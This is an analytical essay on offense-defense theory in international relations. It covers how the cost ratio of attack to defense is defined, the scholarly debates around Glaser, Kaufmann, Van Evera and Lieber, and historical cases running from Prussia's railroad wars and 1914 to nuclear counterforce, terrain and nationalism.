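The table of forts and columns shows how much this can matter. With optimal choices, the balance is 2.2, so a neighbor with twice the defender's resources would score 2/2.2, or 0.91, and should not attack. But suppose the defender's generals have built forts because forts worked in the last war, and the neighbor's generals have noticed what armored columns can do. The balance is then 1.8, so the neighbor scores 1.11 and can win. An analyst who relied on the optimal balance would have wrongly predicted peace, which is the mistake a government most needs to avoid.

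Analysts who use actual doctrines must still compare attack with defense. Fearon's point about tanks in the 1930s applies here too. If German armored divisions would have done just as well against an invader, they may have had little effect on the balance, even with the doctrines of the time.

Analysts have a good reason to keep the optimal balance anyway. Offense-defense theorists say that Europe's leaders before 1914 overestimated the power of attack, and this claim makes sense only if there was a true balance for them to be wrong about. If the analyst built the leaders' doctrines into the measure, their mistake would become part of the balance and could not be identified as a mistake. An accurate measure could also be useful in practice. Lynn-Jones suggests that showing governments how strong defense is might make war less likely, since states often exaggerate the strength of offense.

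The optimal ratio is a reasonable baseline, but it does not reliably predict what a particular government will do next. A researcher who wants to explain decisions needs at least one more variable, either the leaders' beliefs or the plans they have adopted. This limits Glaser and Kaufmann's approach, because the objective balance explains less by itself the more often states depart from their best strategies. Critics such as Shimshoni, who stress the inventiveness of commanders, think states do this often.

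### From pairs of states to the whole system

A ratio for one dyad can't directly explain why some periods had more wars than others. Europe had six great powers in 1914, which makes 15 dyads and 30 balances, since either state in a dyad could be the attacker. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition includes no rule for combining these balances.

Averaging the balances of all dyads would not help much. Four states form six dyads. If every dyad has a compound balance of 3, all six pairs can be secure. If five dyads have a compound balance of 3.5 and the sixth has 0.5, the average is still 3, but the states in the sixth dyad are very insecure, and a war between them could draw in the other two. Weighting the dyads by the size of their states would help only if the dangerous pair were large. Alliances complicate the measurement further, because an attacker strong enough to beat each of its neighbors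 separately may lose to two of them together.

Fearon concludes that giving up a system-wide balance seems to undermine the idea that the offense-defense balance can explain the total amount of war. Glaser and Kaufmann offer a partial answer. When one input takes an extreme value everywhere, as they think nuclear weapons do by strengthening defense, it may push every dyad in the same direction, and the theory can then make predictions for the whole system. This covers only unusual periods, so for the eighteenth or nineteenth century researchers would have to estimate the balance for each dyad separately.

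Lynn-Jones judges the definition complex but manageable. It should help explain arms races, deterrence and the likelihood of war between two particular states, but be of limited use for explaining alliances, the number and size of states, or how much war there is in the international system. Lynn-Jones also notes that the definition is close to net assessment, the analysis of whether one side's forces could carry out a given mission against another's. John Mearsheimer, a leading critic of offense-defense theory, had used net assessment to judge when a state could launch a successful blitzkrieg. His approach differs surprisingly little from that of Glaser and Kaufmann, who defend the theory. Mearsheimer looks at the forces both sides already have, while Glaser and Kaufmann start with the defender's forces and work out what the attacker would have to spend.

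Even without system-wide predictions, researchers can test the theory by checking whether pairs of states with low compound balances fight more often than pairs with high ones. That would arguably be a better test than comparing whole centuries, because there are many more pairs than centuries. But it would test a more modest theory than the one Jervis's readers had come to expect.

### The exchange of 1998–99

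*Correspondence* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998) is a debate over the definition, published in *International Security*. The journal had published Glaser and Kaufmann's article and Van Evera's earlier that year. James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard criticized the two articles in separate letters, and Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann replied.

Critics made the familiar complaints that Van Evera's version combines too many factors and is circular. Davis and Van Evera also debated how leaders' perceptions of the balance relate to the actual balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is less open to the charge of circularity, because two states could have a low ratio and never fight.

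Finel and Goddard had different objections to the cost ratio. In Lynn-Jones's summary, the objections are that the definition leaves out interaction effects in warfare and conflates the balance with other variables, such as power and skill.

Interaction effects arise because the value of a weapon or plan depends on what else is on the battlefield. Tanks that infantry with missiles would easily destroy may do very well if artillery suppresses the infantry. This is a serious problem for anyone who scores weapons individually and adds up the scores. It is less serious for the cost ratio, because Y is the price of a whole force fighting another whole force, and a careful analyst would account for the combinations when estimating it.

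One version of the objection still holds. In the table of forts and columns, the balance is 2.2 if the defender has to commit first and the attacker can respond. If the attacker has to commit first, it chooses artillery, the defender responds with forts, and the attack costs $250 million, which makes the balance 2.5. Both sides choose optimally in each case, so "the best available strategies" do not always determine a single balance, and the analyst has to specify who can see and react to whose preparations. The two values are close in this example, so the order matters little, but they may be further apart in a real dyad.

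Glaser and Kaufmann's reply defended offense-defense theory as a structural theory, which explains what states do by the external constraints and opportunities they face. On this view, an army's competence belongs to the state and not to its surroundings, so it makes sense to remove it from the balance by assuming that everyone is competent. But if an army's officers have never trained to coordinate tanks with aircraft, it is unclear whether a strategy that requires this is "available" to them. An analyst who counts the strategy as available gets a ratio for a war that this army could not fight, and one who excludes it brings skill back into the ratio.

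Prices can cause the confusion with power when an analyst reads the directional balance alone, because a difference in wages can look like an advantage for attack. Suppose an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender. If soldiers cost the same in both countries, the cost ratio is 3. But if the defender is a rich country whose soldiers cost five times as much, the ratio falls to 0.6, and offense seems to have a large advantage although nothing about the fighting has changed. The forecast of who would win is still correct as long as the analyst measures both states' resources in the same currency, since the rich defender's larger budget makes up for its higher wages. The compound balance is also unaffected. The ratio is 15 when the rich state attacks the poor one, and 0.6 times 15 is 9, the same product as when soldiers cost the same and both ratios are 3.

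Power can also affect the ratio through the size of the forces. Y/X is the same at every level of spending only if doubling the defender's spending also doubles what the attacker needs, and there is no general reason why it should. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, Garfinkel (2019) finds that growing investments on both sides favor offense when investment is low and defense when it is high. Two poor states could therefore have a different balance from two rich ones with identical borders and weapons, so an analyst has to give the level of spending along with the ratio.

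## Whether technology favors attack or defense

To estimate a cost ratio, an analyst has to know how much the available weapons help attackers and defenders. Governments tried to settle this weapon by weapon in 1932, at a League of Nations disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February. Britain and others proposed banning the weapons most useful to an aggressor instead of negotiating over the size of armies. The conference accepted the principle in April and told its land, naval and air commissions to identify the weapons that were most offensive, most effective against national defenses or most dangerous to civilians.

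Each government's answer depended heavily on which weapons it owned. Britain and the United States, which had large battle fleets, classed the submarine as offensive and the battleship as defensive, while countries with small navies said the opposite. France would call a tank offensive only if it weighed about 70 tons, slightly more than the heaviest French tank. Germany argued that the Treaty of Versailles already listed the offensive weapons, since it barred Germany from having tanks, heavy guns, submarines and military aircraft. The commissions could report little except their disagreements. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference wound down the next year.

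Self-interest explains much of this, so the failure doesn't prove that weapons can't be classified. But an impartial panel would have struggled too, because a heavy gun that can destroy a border fortress can also destroy an army assembling to attack one. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at.

The delegates needed to identify weapons that only an aggressor would want, which is a question of distinguishability. The offense-defense balance depends only on whether attacking gets cheaper relative to defending once both sides have the weapon, and that can be determined even for a weapon that every army would buy.

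### Mobility and firepower

Blagden reports that most offense-defense theorists have settled on two rules of thumb. Technology that makes armies more mobile favors attack, and technology that gives them more firepower favors defense.

The rule that mobility favors attack comes from how an attack on a defended front works. The attacker first has to break through the line, which is easier if it can assemble a superior force at one point before the defender notices. It then has to push troops through the gap into the rear, where they can cut supply roads and surround the units still holding the front, while the defender rushes in reserves to form a new line. Suppose the reserves need 24 hours to arrive. If the attackers are on foot and can advance 15 kilometers in that time, the defender loses a strip of ground 15 kilometers deep, and the attacker has to start again. Attackers in vehicles that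 cover 60 kilometers a day might overrun the headquarters and rail junctions that the defender needs to form a new line.

John Mearsheimer disagreed with this rule in the 1983 book *Conventional Deterrence*, because a defender can use mobile forces too. In the example, if trucks bring the reserves up in 6 hours instead of 24, attackers moving at 60 kilometers a day will have gone only 15 kilometers when the reserves arrive, the same distance as before. A new form of transport therefore favors the side whose movement it speeds up more. Attackers have to cross broken ground under fire, while the defender's reserves travel mostly on their own roads and railroads, so a tracked, armored vehicle should help the attacker more than a train does.

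The firepower rule depends on attackers being more exposed than defenders. Defenders can shoot from trenches, but attackers have to leave cover to advance. Infantry advancing at 100 meters a minute spend one minute in range of muskets accurate to about 100 meters, so a defender who fires three times a minute gets three shots. If the defenders have rifles effective at 800 meters, the attackers spend eight minutes in range, and a defender who fires ten aimed rounds a minute can fire 80.

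Political scientist Keir Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) challenged both rules. Besides bringing up reserves, mobile defenders can retreat to gain time and counterattack to recover what they lost. Attackers need firepower to break through before reinforcements arrive, to keep defenders under cover during the advance, and to hit them as they withdraw.

All of this is true, but it doesn't show that attackers and defenders benefit equally. Machine guns can help an attacker and still help the defender far more. Only evidence from wars can show which side gains more from mobility or firepower.

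### Lieber's test

Lieber looked for that evidence in the 2000 article and in the book *War and the Engineers*, first published in 2005. To make offense-defense theory testable, he reduced it to a core claim about technology. Blagden lists the usual reasons for this reduction. Technology is the only factor that every version of the theory includes. Geography and similar factors differ from case to case, so they can't support general predictions about the international system. And a theory with enough factors can explain any war after the fact.

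Lieber also left out doctrine. According to Damon Coletta's review of *War and the Engineers*, Lieber argued that equipment is easier to measure and that powerful armies quickly learn to get the most out of new technology. The second argument is close to Glaser and Kaufmann's optimality assumption, although Lieber used it to criticize the theory they defended.

The test covers four innovations that dramatically changed the mobility or firepower of armies. According to the theory, railroads and tanks should have favored offense, while nuclear weapons and the small arms and artillery of the late nineteenth century should have favored defense. Pavelec (2009), in another review of the book, explains that Lieber examined both military and political outcomes. For each innovation, Lieber asked whether it affected fighting as the theory predicts and whether leaders' beliefs about it drove their decisions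 for war or peace.

Offense-defense theory needs two claims to be true: that technology can favor attack or defense, and that leaders' beliefs about this balance affect whether they go to war. If tanks made conquest easier but no leader cared, they would change tactics without making war more likely. Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favors attack or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on how likely war is.

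Coletta objects that the book doesn't address Van Evera's theory as he stated it, because he never separated technology from organization and doctrine. That is a fair defense of Van Evera, but it doesn't apply to Lynn-Jones, whose 1995 definition of the balance relies on technology alone.

### Railroads and Prussia's wars

Railroads seem to fit the theory well. In 1866 Prussia used five lines to bring nearly 200,000 men to the Austrian frontier in about three weeks, while Austria had a single line to the same theater. The Prussian armies converged on the Austrians at Königgrätz on July 3 and beat them, and the fighting ended within weeks. In 1870 the German states again deployed quickly by rail and caught the French army during a chaotic mobilization. One French army surrendered at Sedan in early September and another at Metz in October.

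But trains helped the Prussians much less once they crossed the border. They walked to Königgrätz while their supplies piled up at railheads far behind them. In France, the fortress of Toul blocked the main line toward Paris until late September 1870, and the retreating French had blown up a tunnel farther along it. An invader has to capture and repair the railroads it uses, while a defender falls back along a network that still works. This favored the French in 1914, when General Joffre moved troops by train from the eastern frontier toward Paris in time for the counterattack on the Marne, as the German right wing marched away from its railheads.

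Lieber finds that armies can use new mobility at the tactical or operational level for either defensive or offensive strategic goals. This seems right for railroads and fits Mearsheimer's objection. A train speeds up movement behind a front much more than movement through it.

Prussia's advantage of five railway lines to one also reflects the balance of power more than the offense-defense balance. If Austria had built five lines too, it could have met the Prussians sooner and in better order. Königgrätz is also hard to reconcile with the rule that firepower favors defense. The Prussians carried a breech-loading rifle that a soldier could reload lying down, several times faster than the Austrians could reload their muzzle-loaders. Prussian rifle fire broke up Austrian bayonet charges, so the invading army won partly by fighting defensively in repeated firefights.

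Lieber finds that Prussia fought to improve its position relative to its rivals. Bismarck wanted to push Austria out of German affairs and unite the German states under Prussia, and railroads did not give him that aim. A defender of the theory could still argue that railroads affected the crisis. Austria expected its mobilization to take about twice as long as Prussia's, so it started first, in the spring of 1866, which let Bismarck present Prussia as the threatened party. But this is evidence for a first-move advantage, which Glaser and Kaufmann exclude from the offense-defense balance.

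### Rifles, artillery and 1914

Firepower had its clearest effect in the First World War. By 1914 infantry had magazine rifles and machine guns, supported by field guns that could fire 15 or more shells a minute. On August 22, 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died, most of them while attacking. Once the armies had dug in, no offensive before 1918 moved the Western Front by much more than ten kilometers.

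Lieber doubts that even this shows a lasting advantage for defense. In Coletta's summary, Lieber argues that soldiers can overcome firepower with duck-and-cover tactics, as Germany's offensive of March 1918 illustrates. German guns fired about a million shells in five hours, small groups of infantry slipped past the surviving strongpoints, and the attackers advanced up to 65 kilometers in two weeks. So firepower could also help an attacker break through. The attackers then outran their guns and supplies, and Allied reserves arrived to close the gap. Given the rule about mobility, one would expect an army on foot to fail in this way.

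Firepower did favor defense for most of the war, at least on the Western Front, but Europe's governments had gone to war anyway. Offense-defense theorists explain this by saying that leaders misread the technology. Van Evera (1984) called the error a "cult of the offensive" and found that every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913. German generals and publicists stridently praised attack. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a popular military writer, also made a false claim about the offense-defense balance itself, that "the superiority of offensive warfare under modern conditions is greater than formerly".

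*Tulta päin!*, Petteri Jouko's article on French military thought before 1914, describes how the army came to believe that the superior morale of attacking troops could make up for deficiencies in equipment. In the decade before the war, this idea became a tactical doctrine and part of the war plans. Jouko attributes the doctrine's failure mainly to the amount of firepower that both sides used.

Observers could have known before 1914 that frontal assaults would bring enormous losses, but it was much less clear whether an army could still win by accepting those losses or by marching around the enemy's flank. The American Civil War had ended with months of trench warfare around Petersburg, and Turkish riflemen in earthworks had cut down Russian attackers at Plevna in 1877. In the late 1890s Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, predicted that armies would fight the next great war from trenches and that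 it would become a contest of endurance. But in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905 the Japanese attacked Russian trenches and machine guns again and again, lost enormous numbers of men, and won the war. European observers could reasonably conclude that attacks were still possible for an army willing to accept such losses.

Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, writes that Germany's military leaders noticed the changes in technology and drew conclusions from them. They recognized that Germany had to prevent a long war of attrition, which led to the Schlieffen Plan, a rapid offensive against France before the whole army turned east. Schlieffen was sure that France would fall within weeks, but others in the army disagreed. Stein reports that Schlieffen's successor, the younger Moltke, eventually became convinced that the war would be long even if Germany carried out the plan.

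Moltke is also one of the generals Van Evera quotes in praise of the offensive. Someone can believe that attacking is the best way to fight a war on two fronts and still expect the war to be long and terrible, which weakens such quotations as evidence that leaders thought conquest would be easy.

In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory*, Lieber (2007) draws on newer historical research to argue that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his account, they did not misjudge modern warfare, rely on a blueprint for quick victory, or attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, offense-defense theory loses its standard example, because neither the real balance nor a false belief about it would explain Germany's decision.

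Jack Snyder, whose own work had helped establish the idea of a cult of the offensive, replied in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). In a passage Blagden quotes, he argues that most states would take more power or wealth if they had an opportunity to do so without losing too much, so the disagreement is about what counts as an opportunity. Leaders who correctly expected heavy casualties may still have been wrong about whether they could win, because they thought clever maneuver could get around the defender's advantage in each battle.

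German generals feared that Russia's military program, due for completion around 1917, would leave Germany hopelessly behind, and Moltke had been urging an early war since at least 1912. If Germany mainly wanted safety, this fear makes sense only if its leaders doubted that they could defend their border against a stronger Russia. Had they firmly believed in defense, they could have waited. If Germany wanted to dominate the continent, a stronger Russia was a problem even if the border was secure. So evidence about what German leaders expected from modern weapons can't settle the debate without evidence about what they wanted. Lieber has made the simple story of a short-war illusion hard to defend for Germany, but he has not shown that Germany would have fought if its leaders had thought victory impossible.

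### Tanks and the fall of France

Ever since 1940, people have cited Germany's defeat of France as proof that tanks favor offense. Germany attacked in the west in May, and France signed an armistice on June 22. German armor reached the Channel ten days into the campaign, after covering more than 200 kilometers in a week. The attackers of 1918 had failed to exploit their breakthroughs in this way.

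When Germany invaded France in 1940, it had only about 2,400 tanks, fewer than the French and British had combined, and only ten of its divisions were armored. It won because it had a better plan and used its forces better. The Germans concentrated their armor in the Ardennes, where the French expected no major attack, while the French sent some of their best mobile forces into the Low Countries. Even the breakthrough at Sedan was largely the work of infantry and engineers, who crossed the Meuse in rubber boats under heavy air cover before the tanks could follow. If the French had used their tanks as well as the Germans did, they might have avoided defeat with the same technology.

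For that reason the years 1943 to 1945 are a fairer test. By then all the major armies understood armored warfare and had antitank guns, mines and mobile reserves to counter it. At Kursk in July 1943 the Germans attacked a Soviet position several belts deep and advanced about 35 kilometers at most before they gave up. A year later in Normandy, three British armored divisions attacked east of Caen, lost hundreds of tanks and gained roughly 11 kilometers. Successful attackers usually had a large material advantage, as the Soviets did in the summer of 1944 when they destroyed the German army group in Belarus.

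Still, the Red Army advanced some 1,500 kilometers, from Kursk to Berlin, in 22 months between 1943 and 1945. On the Somme in 1916, the British and French also had more men and guns than the defenders, but they advanced only about ten kilometers in four and a half months. The comparison is imperfect because the eastern front was much longer and its defenders more thinly spread, and because trucks, radios and aircraft had all improved along with tanks. Mechanization probably made attacking easier than it had been in 1916, but by much less than the fall of France suggests.

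The political evidence is mixed as well. Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939 and ordered an attack on France that autumn, when the plan was a push through Belgium that many of his generals expected to end in stalemate. Lieber can fairly say that the ambition came before any faith in armored warfare. But bad weather and the generals' objections repeatedly delayed the attack, and Germany attacked only after Hitler had adopted the Ardennes plan, which promised a quick victory, in February 1940. Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* argues that leaders typically hold back when they expect a war of attrition and attack when they see a way to win quickly. On that view, the prospects of armored warfare affected when the army was ready to act on Hitler's aims, though they were not the source of those aims.

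Coletta also contrasts Lieber's account of blitzkrieg as a sudden revelation in May 1940 with Adam Stulberg and Michael Salomone's 2007 book *Managing Defense Transformation*, which describes years of German reorganization and experiment between the wars. Lieber leaves out doctrine on the assumption that powerful armies optimize quickly. That assumption does not always hold if the German army needed years to learn what tanks could do and the French army had the tanks but not the methods.

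### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of firepower, and most proponents of the theory think they strongly favor defense. A fairly small arsenal is enough to deter an invader by threatening its cities. US defense analysts estimated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would have added almost nothing to the industrial damage.

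An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one in a surprise attack. On average, five missiles would survive, and the chance that none would survive is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

If defense is this strong, nuclear powers with secure arsenals should not fight major wars against each other, and they should have little reason to race for more weapons or worry about small shifts in relative power. The prediction about war has held up well, and Fearon counts the nuclear era in the theory's favor. But the superpowers competed more than the theory predicts. The US arsenal peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet arsenal at about 40,000 in the 1980s. The two countries also confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba. Lieber treats such brinkmanship,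 in which each side raises the risk of disaster to make the other give way, as a method of getting around nuclear firepower.

Lieber and Daryl Press have since argued that the competition made sense. Their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* holds that a secure arsenal is hard to build, that an enemy may later find a way to threaten it, and that governments can't be sure how much retaliation will deter. Much of their evidence concerns counterforce, the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can use them. In a 2017 article they estimated that a US submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance three decades later.

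With two warheads aimed at each silo, and assuming they fail independently, the chance of destroying it rises from 17 percent to 96 percent. An attacker would then have about a two-in-three chance of destroying all the missiles of an opponent with ten silos, but less than a 2 percent chance against an opponent with 100. These figures assume that the opponent does not launch first and has no missiles hidden on trucks or submarines. Even so, they explain why a country with a small arsenal might want a much larger one. China, which kept a small nuclear force for decades, has built more than 300 new silos since about 2020.

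Some defenders of the theory reply that the arms race was a mistake. Jervis argued in the 1980s that American planners kept applying prenuclear ideas to weapons that had made those ideas obsolete. This may be true, but the theory already explains 1914 as a mistake. If the superpowers' behavior over four decades was a mistake too, the real balance explains rather little about how governments arm.

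Blagden's reply is better. He argues that states pursue counterforce because it might make attack feasible again, so the competition is evidence that they care about the relative ease of attack and defense. Lieber and Press's figures for destroying silos are estimates of how hard it is to disarm an opponent. Their work is good evidence that nuclear weapons did not fix the balance permanently, but much weaker evidence that there is no balance to measure.

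Coletta adds that leaders' views of these weapons can change. Ronald Reagan publicly rejected relying on mutual assured destruction, but later joined Soviet leaders in declaring that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Arms control talks also let each side learn about the other's forces, which can correct overoptimistic estimates of what a first strike would achieve.

### Motives and opportunities

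Lieber's alternative to offense-defense theory is "technological opportunism", the view that states want power and use whatever technology they have to get it, including technology that looks defensive. In September 1939, for instance, fortifications along the French border helped Germany hold the west with a thin force while it sent nearly all its armor into Poland. In this view, whether states go to war depends on the balance of power and on what they want from one another.

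But opportunistic states still need opportunities, and the offense-defense balance helps determine which ones they have. Blagden therefore treats the balance as an intervening variable, meaning that it affects whether a motive for war leads to an attack. Imagine a government that wants two provinces equally. It can take one with its existing army, but taking the other would require five years of war. The government is much more likely to attack the first. A historian of that war would find plenty of documents about ambition and perhaps very few about the difficulty of attacking, because that difficulty had already deterred the government from attacking the second province.

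Lieber's political evidence comes from wars that broke out, which is a problem because, as Blagden notes, at least one side in any such war thought conditions were good enough to gamble. Prussia's wars and the wars of 1914 and 1939 can therefore show that motives mattered, but not how many other wars the difficulty of attacking prevented. Blagden suggests studying attacks that leaders postponed and later carried out, since these leave a record of both the restraint and the decision to go ahead. For example, Germany postponed its attack in the west from autumn 1939 to May 1940.

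Lieber also infers too quickly that the balance is unimportant if offensive and defensive weapons can't be distinguished. If aggressors and defenders would buy the same tanks, their purchases don't reveal their intentions, but the tanks may still lower the cost of attacking relative to defending. Glaser and Kaufmann maintain that analysts can measure the balance even when they can't tell offensive from defensive forces. The balance of power isn't an easy substitute because, as Coletta points out, it also depends on skill, geography and domestic unity, which Lieber excluded from the theory he was testing because they were hard to measure.

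Lieber is most persuasive when he argues against the hope behind the Geneva conference, that states could reassure one another by choosing the right weapons. Blagden agrees with him. An aggressor can buy forces that look defensive and wait, or use them differently later, so a cautious neighbor has little reason to trust what it sees. A government can still arrange its own forces so that neither side gains much by striking first, which makes an attack less tempting even if no one believes the government's intentions are good.

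## Geography, nationalism and other inputs to the balance

An attack with the same weapons can be easy in one place and disastrous in another. To estimate the cost ratio for a pair of states, an analyst therefore has to consider technology and also the land and water between them, the length of the front, how willingly their people fight, and what an invader can seize along the way. Scholars mostly agree that these factors matter in war but disagree about how many belong in the offense-defense balance.

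### Terrain, distance and water

Rough terrain makes attacking harder by limiting where the attacker can go. If only two roads cross a mountain range, the defender can concentrate on those roads instead of spreading out as it would on a plain. Forests, buildings and other cover hide defenders until the attackers are close, which wastes much of the attackers' long-range firepower. Blagden notes that American weapons were less useful in the jungles of Vietnam than they presumably would have been in central Europe.

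Distance favors the defender because an invading army becomes harder to supply as it advances. Suppose the army uses 1,000 tons of supplies a day, and each of its trucks carries 5 tons and drives 200 kilometers a day. When the army is 100 kilometers from its depot, a round trip takes a day and 200 trucks are enough. At 400 kilometers, a round trip takes four days and the army needs 800 trucks. Meanwhile, the defender's supply lines get shorter as it falls back toward its own depots. Van Evera adds that a large country is harder to conquer if its vital industries lie deep in the interior, where an invader can't overrun them quickly.

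An attacker who must cross water also has to pay for transport. In Blagden's example, the money that would buy rifles for two soldiers on land might buy a rifle and a boat for one marine. If boats double the attacker's cost per soldier, an attacker-to-defender cost ratio of 1.5 becomes 3, without counting any boats lost in the crossing.

Geography often protects only one of the two states. Until June 1967 Syria held the Golan Heights, a plateau that rises steeply above the farms and towns of northeastern Israel. Syrian guns could fire down into the valley, while Israeli attackers would have to climb a fortified slope. After Israel captured the plateau, the slope was behind its own lines and Damascus was only about 60 kilometers away. Suppose, for simplicity, that attacking the state on the heights takes four times the defender's spending, and that attacking from the heights takes 1.5 times.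 The compound balance, the product of these two ratios, is 6 whichever state holds the plateau. Defense therefore appears strong, but each state has a powerful reason to want the heights. A buffer zone that neither army may enter in peacetime can ease this problem, and Van Evera lists such zones among the obstacles to conquest.

The English Channel is equally wide in both directions, so its width cannot explain why it has protected Britain more than the Continent. In 1940 the Royal Navy could contest a German crossing. By 1944 the Allies controlled the sea and the air, and the Channel no longer kept them out of France. The balance of naval power explains much of this difference. But even with equal resources, Britain would have an advantage over a continental rival, because it could spend most of its money on ships and aircraft while its rival also had to guard land borders.

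Water can also make a state vulnerable to blockade, which Van Evera counts as part of geography. Britain, for example, depended on imported food. In April 1917, no army could have landed there, but German submarines and other weapons sank more than 800,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping.

### The force-to-space ratio

The force-to-space ratio is the number of troops available for each kilometer of front. It can determine whether two armies get stuck or start to maneuver, even if their weapons and numbers stay the same.

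If two armies have 40 divisions each, and one division can firmly hold 5 kilometers, each side needs 20 divisions to hold a 100-kilometer front and has 20 in reserve. An attacker that sends its whole reserve to a 20-kilometer sector has 24 divisions there, including the four already in place. The defender also has four in place, and its reserve, waiting near the middle of the front, is never much more than 50 kilometers away. If that reserve arrives in time, the defender also has 24 divisions in the sector.

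On a 400-kilometer front, 40 divisions can't hold the whole line firmly. If the defender spreads them evenly, only two stand in any 20-kilometer sector. An attacker with 40 divisions can screen the rest of the front with half of them and hit those two with the other 20. If a more careful defender keeps 20 divisions in reserve, each division in the line has to cover 20 kilometers, and the reserve might be 200 kilometers from the breakthrough.

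In the First World War, the Western Front barely moved in 1915. On the far longer Eastern Front, German and Austro-Hungarian troops broke through at Gorlice in May and pushed the Russians back several hundred kilometers by autumn. Russia was also desperately short of shells and rifles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the front's length, but Germany used much the same weapons on both fronts.

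Bigger armies can therefore help either offense or defense. Van Evera argues that the mass armies of revolutionary France strengthened offense because they could sweep past border forts without leaving most of their troops behind to besiege them. Once armies were large enough to cover an entire frontier, as in France after 1914, attackers had no flank to go around, and further growth helped the defense. This means a disarmament agreement could help the attacker. If the two armies on the 100-kilometer front each cut their forces to 20 divisions, they could still man the line, but neither would have any reserve to stop a breakthrough.

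### Nationalism and popular government

Nationalism helped the attacker in the 1790s. Eighteenth-century rulers kept their soldiers close to supply depots, partly because soldiers sent out to forage might desert. French revolutionary soldiers believed in their cause, so commanders could let them forage. In Van Evera's account, this freed the French armies from much of the supply system that had kept earlier armies near home.

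Nationalism also helped defenders, as France found in Spain after 1808. By 1810 France had more than 300,000 troops there, but Marshal Masséna could take only about 65,000 of them into Portugal against Wellington. Many of the others were guarding roads, towns and convoys against guerrillas, or fighting what remained of the Spanish army. An estimate of the troops needed to conquer Spain would have been far too low if it had counted only those needed to win battles, because most of the effort went into trying to hold the country.

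Van Evera looks at popular government rather than nationalism itself. He thinks popular regimes probably made conquest easier until about 1800 and have made it harder since, because cheap rifles, mortars and mines let citizens fight on after their army has lost. A government has to trust its citizens before it can arm them, so he judges that Switzerland could use a guerrilla strategy but Guatemala could not. Unpopular rulers may even lose people to the invader. Sparta, for example, feared that slaves and dissident tribes would join an enemy army as it advanced.

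The date of about 1800 fits Spain, but the explanation fits less well. Spain's guerrillas mostly used muskets, which Van Evera considers poorly suited to this kind of war, and they fought for an absolute monarch held captive in France. National feeling seems to have mattered there without either popular government or modern small arms, so an analyst should probably estimate national feeling separately from both.

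### Paying for conquest with captured resources

Resources are cumulative when a conqueror can use what it captures. Germany occupied the Czech lands in March 1939 almost without fighting and took over their arms factories. More than 300 of the roughly 2,400 tanks that Germany sent west in May 1940 were Czech-built, so the occupation directly made the next conquest easier.

Defenders benefit when they can keep an attacker from using the resources it captures. Germany drove into the Caucasus in the summer of 1942 largely to get oil, and it reached the Maikop fields in August. Soviet crews had already wrecked the wells and equipment, and the Germans got almost no oil before they retreated the following winter.

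Lynn-Jones separates three meanings of cumulativity: a territory may contain resources that a conqueror can exploit for any purpose, those resources may help pay for the conquest itself, or they may finance further conquests. The differences matter for the cost ratio. Suppose an attacker needs $300 million of forces to beat a defender with $100 million. If it can capture and use $100 million of fuel and weapons during the campaign, it has to supply only $200 million itself, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2. If it gains the resources only after the war, the ratio for that war is still 3, although the attacker has a stronger motive and may find its next war easier.

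It is also unclear whether the cumulativity of resources is a cause or an effect of easy conquest. Van Evera says that resources become more cumulative when conquest is easy, because a small gain can then lead to a larger one. Lynn-Jones treats cumulativity as a cause of easier expansion, and says the two views differ because he and Van Evera use the word differently. A researcher who adopts both usages risks counting the same thing as an input to the balance and as evidence of its effects.

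### Where to stop

The narrowest definition of the balance, which Lynn-Jones defended in 1995, counts only technology. Jervis emphasized technology but also wrote about how oceans and mountains protect states. Lieber groups him with the narrow school, while Blagden thinks his attention to geography puts him among those who favor a broader definition.

Glaser and Kaufmann count every material factor that has a sizable effect on the cost of attacking: technology, geography, the size of forces, nationalism and cumulativity. They argue for this longer list because governments consider all of these factors when they judge whether an attack would succeed. An analyst who leaves out the English Channel, for example, will get the wrong ratio for a German invasion of Britain.

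Van Evera also includes doctrine, deployments and diplomacy. One of his examples is Stalin's decision to move most of the Red Army out of strong defensive positions and into the territories he seized between 1939 and 1941. The move put the troops in a better position to attack Germany but also made them much easier for Germany to attack. Glaser and Kaufmann assume that states act optimally, so their measure would exclude most of this effect if the forward deployment was a blunder. Their ratio measures how well the Soviet Union could have defended itself, while Van Evera's broader balance is closer to the situation Hitler faced in June 1941.

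Adding inputs makes the offense-defense balance describe a particular attack better but a historical period worse because, as Lynn-Jones objects, it combines technology that most major powers can acquire with geography that differs from state to state.

### Whether alliances belong in the balance

Van Evera argues that three diplomatic arrangements strengthen defense by giving an aggressor more opponents. In a collective security system, states promise to help any member that another member attacks. In a defensive alliance, they promise to help each other against outsiders. Bismarck built a network of these alliances between 1879 and 1887, and Van Evera credits it with discouraging aggression across central and eastern Europe. Neutral states may also "balance" by joining the weaker side, as Britain traditionally did in Europe.

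Critics say that including alliances pushes the theory toward tautology, but whether it does depends on the evidence used to judge an alliance's strength. If a historian decides that the alliances of the 1880s were strong because nobody attacked, the claim that strong alliances prevented war is circular. The claim can be tested if the historian judges their strength from treaties, military plans and past behavior, since states with strong allies may turn out to have been attacked anyway. But this would largely test whether alliances deter war, not whether war is rarer when weapons and terrain favor defense. Lynn-Jones makes the related point that Van Evera's balance includes so many possible causes of war that it necessarily explains more wars than a balance based on technology.

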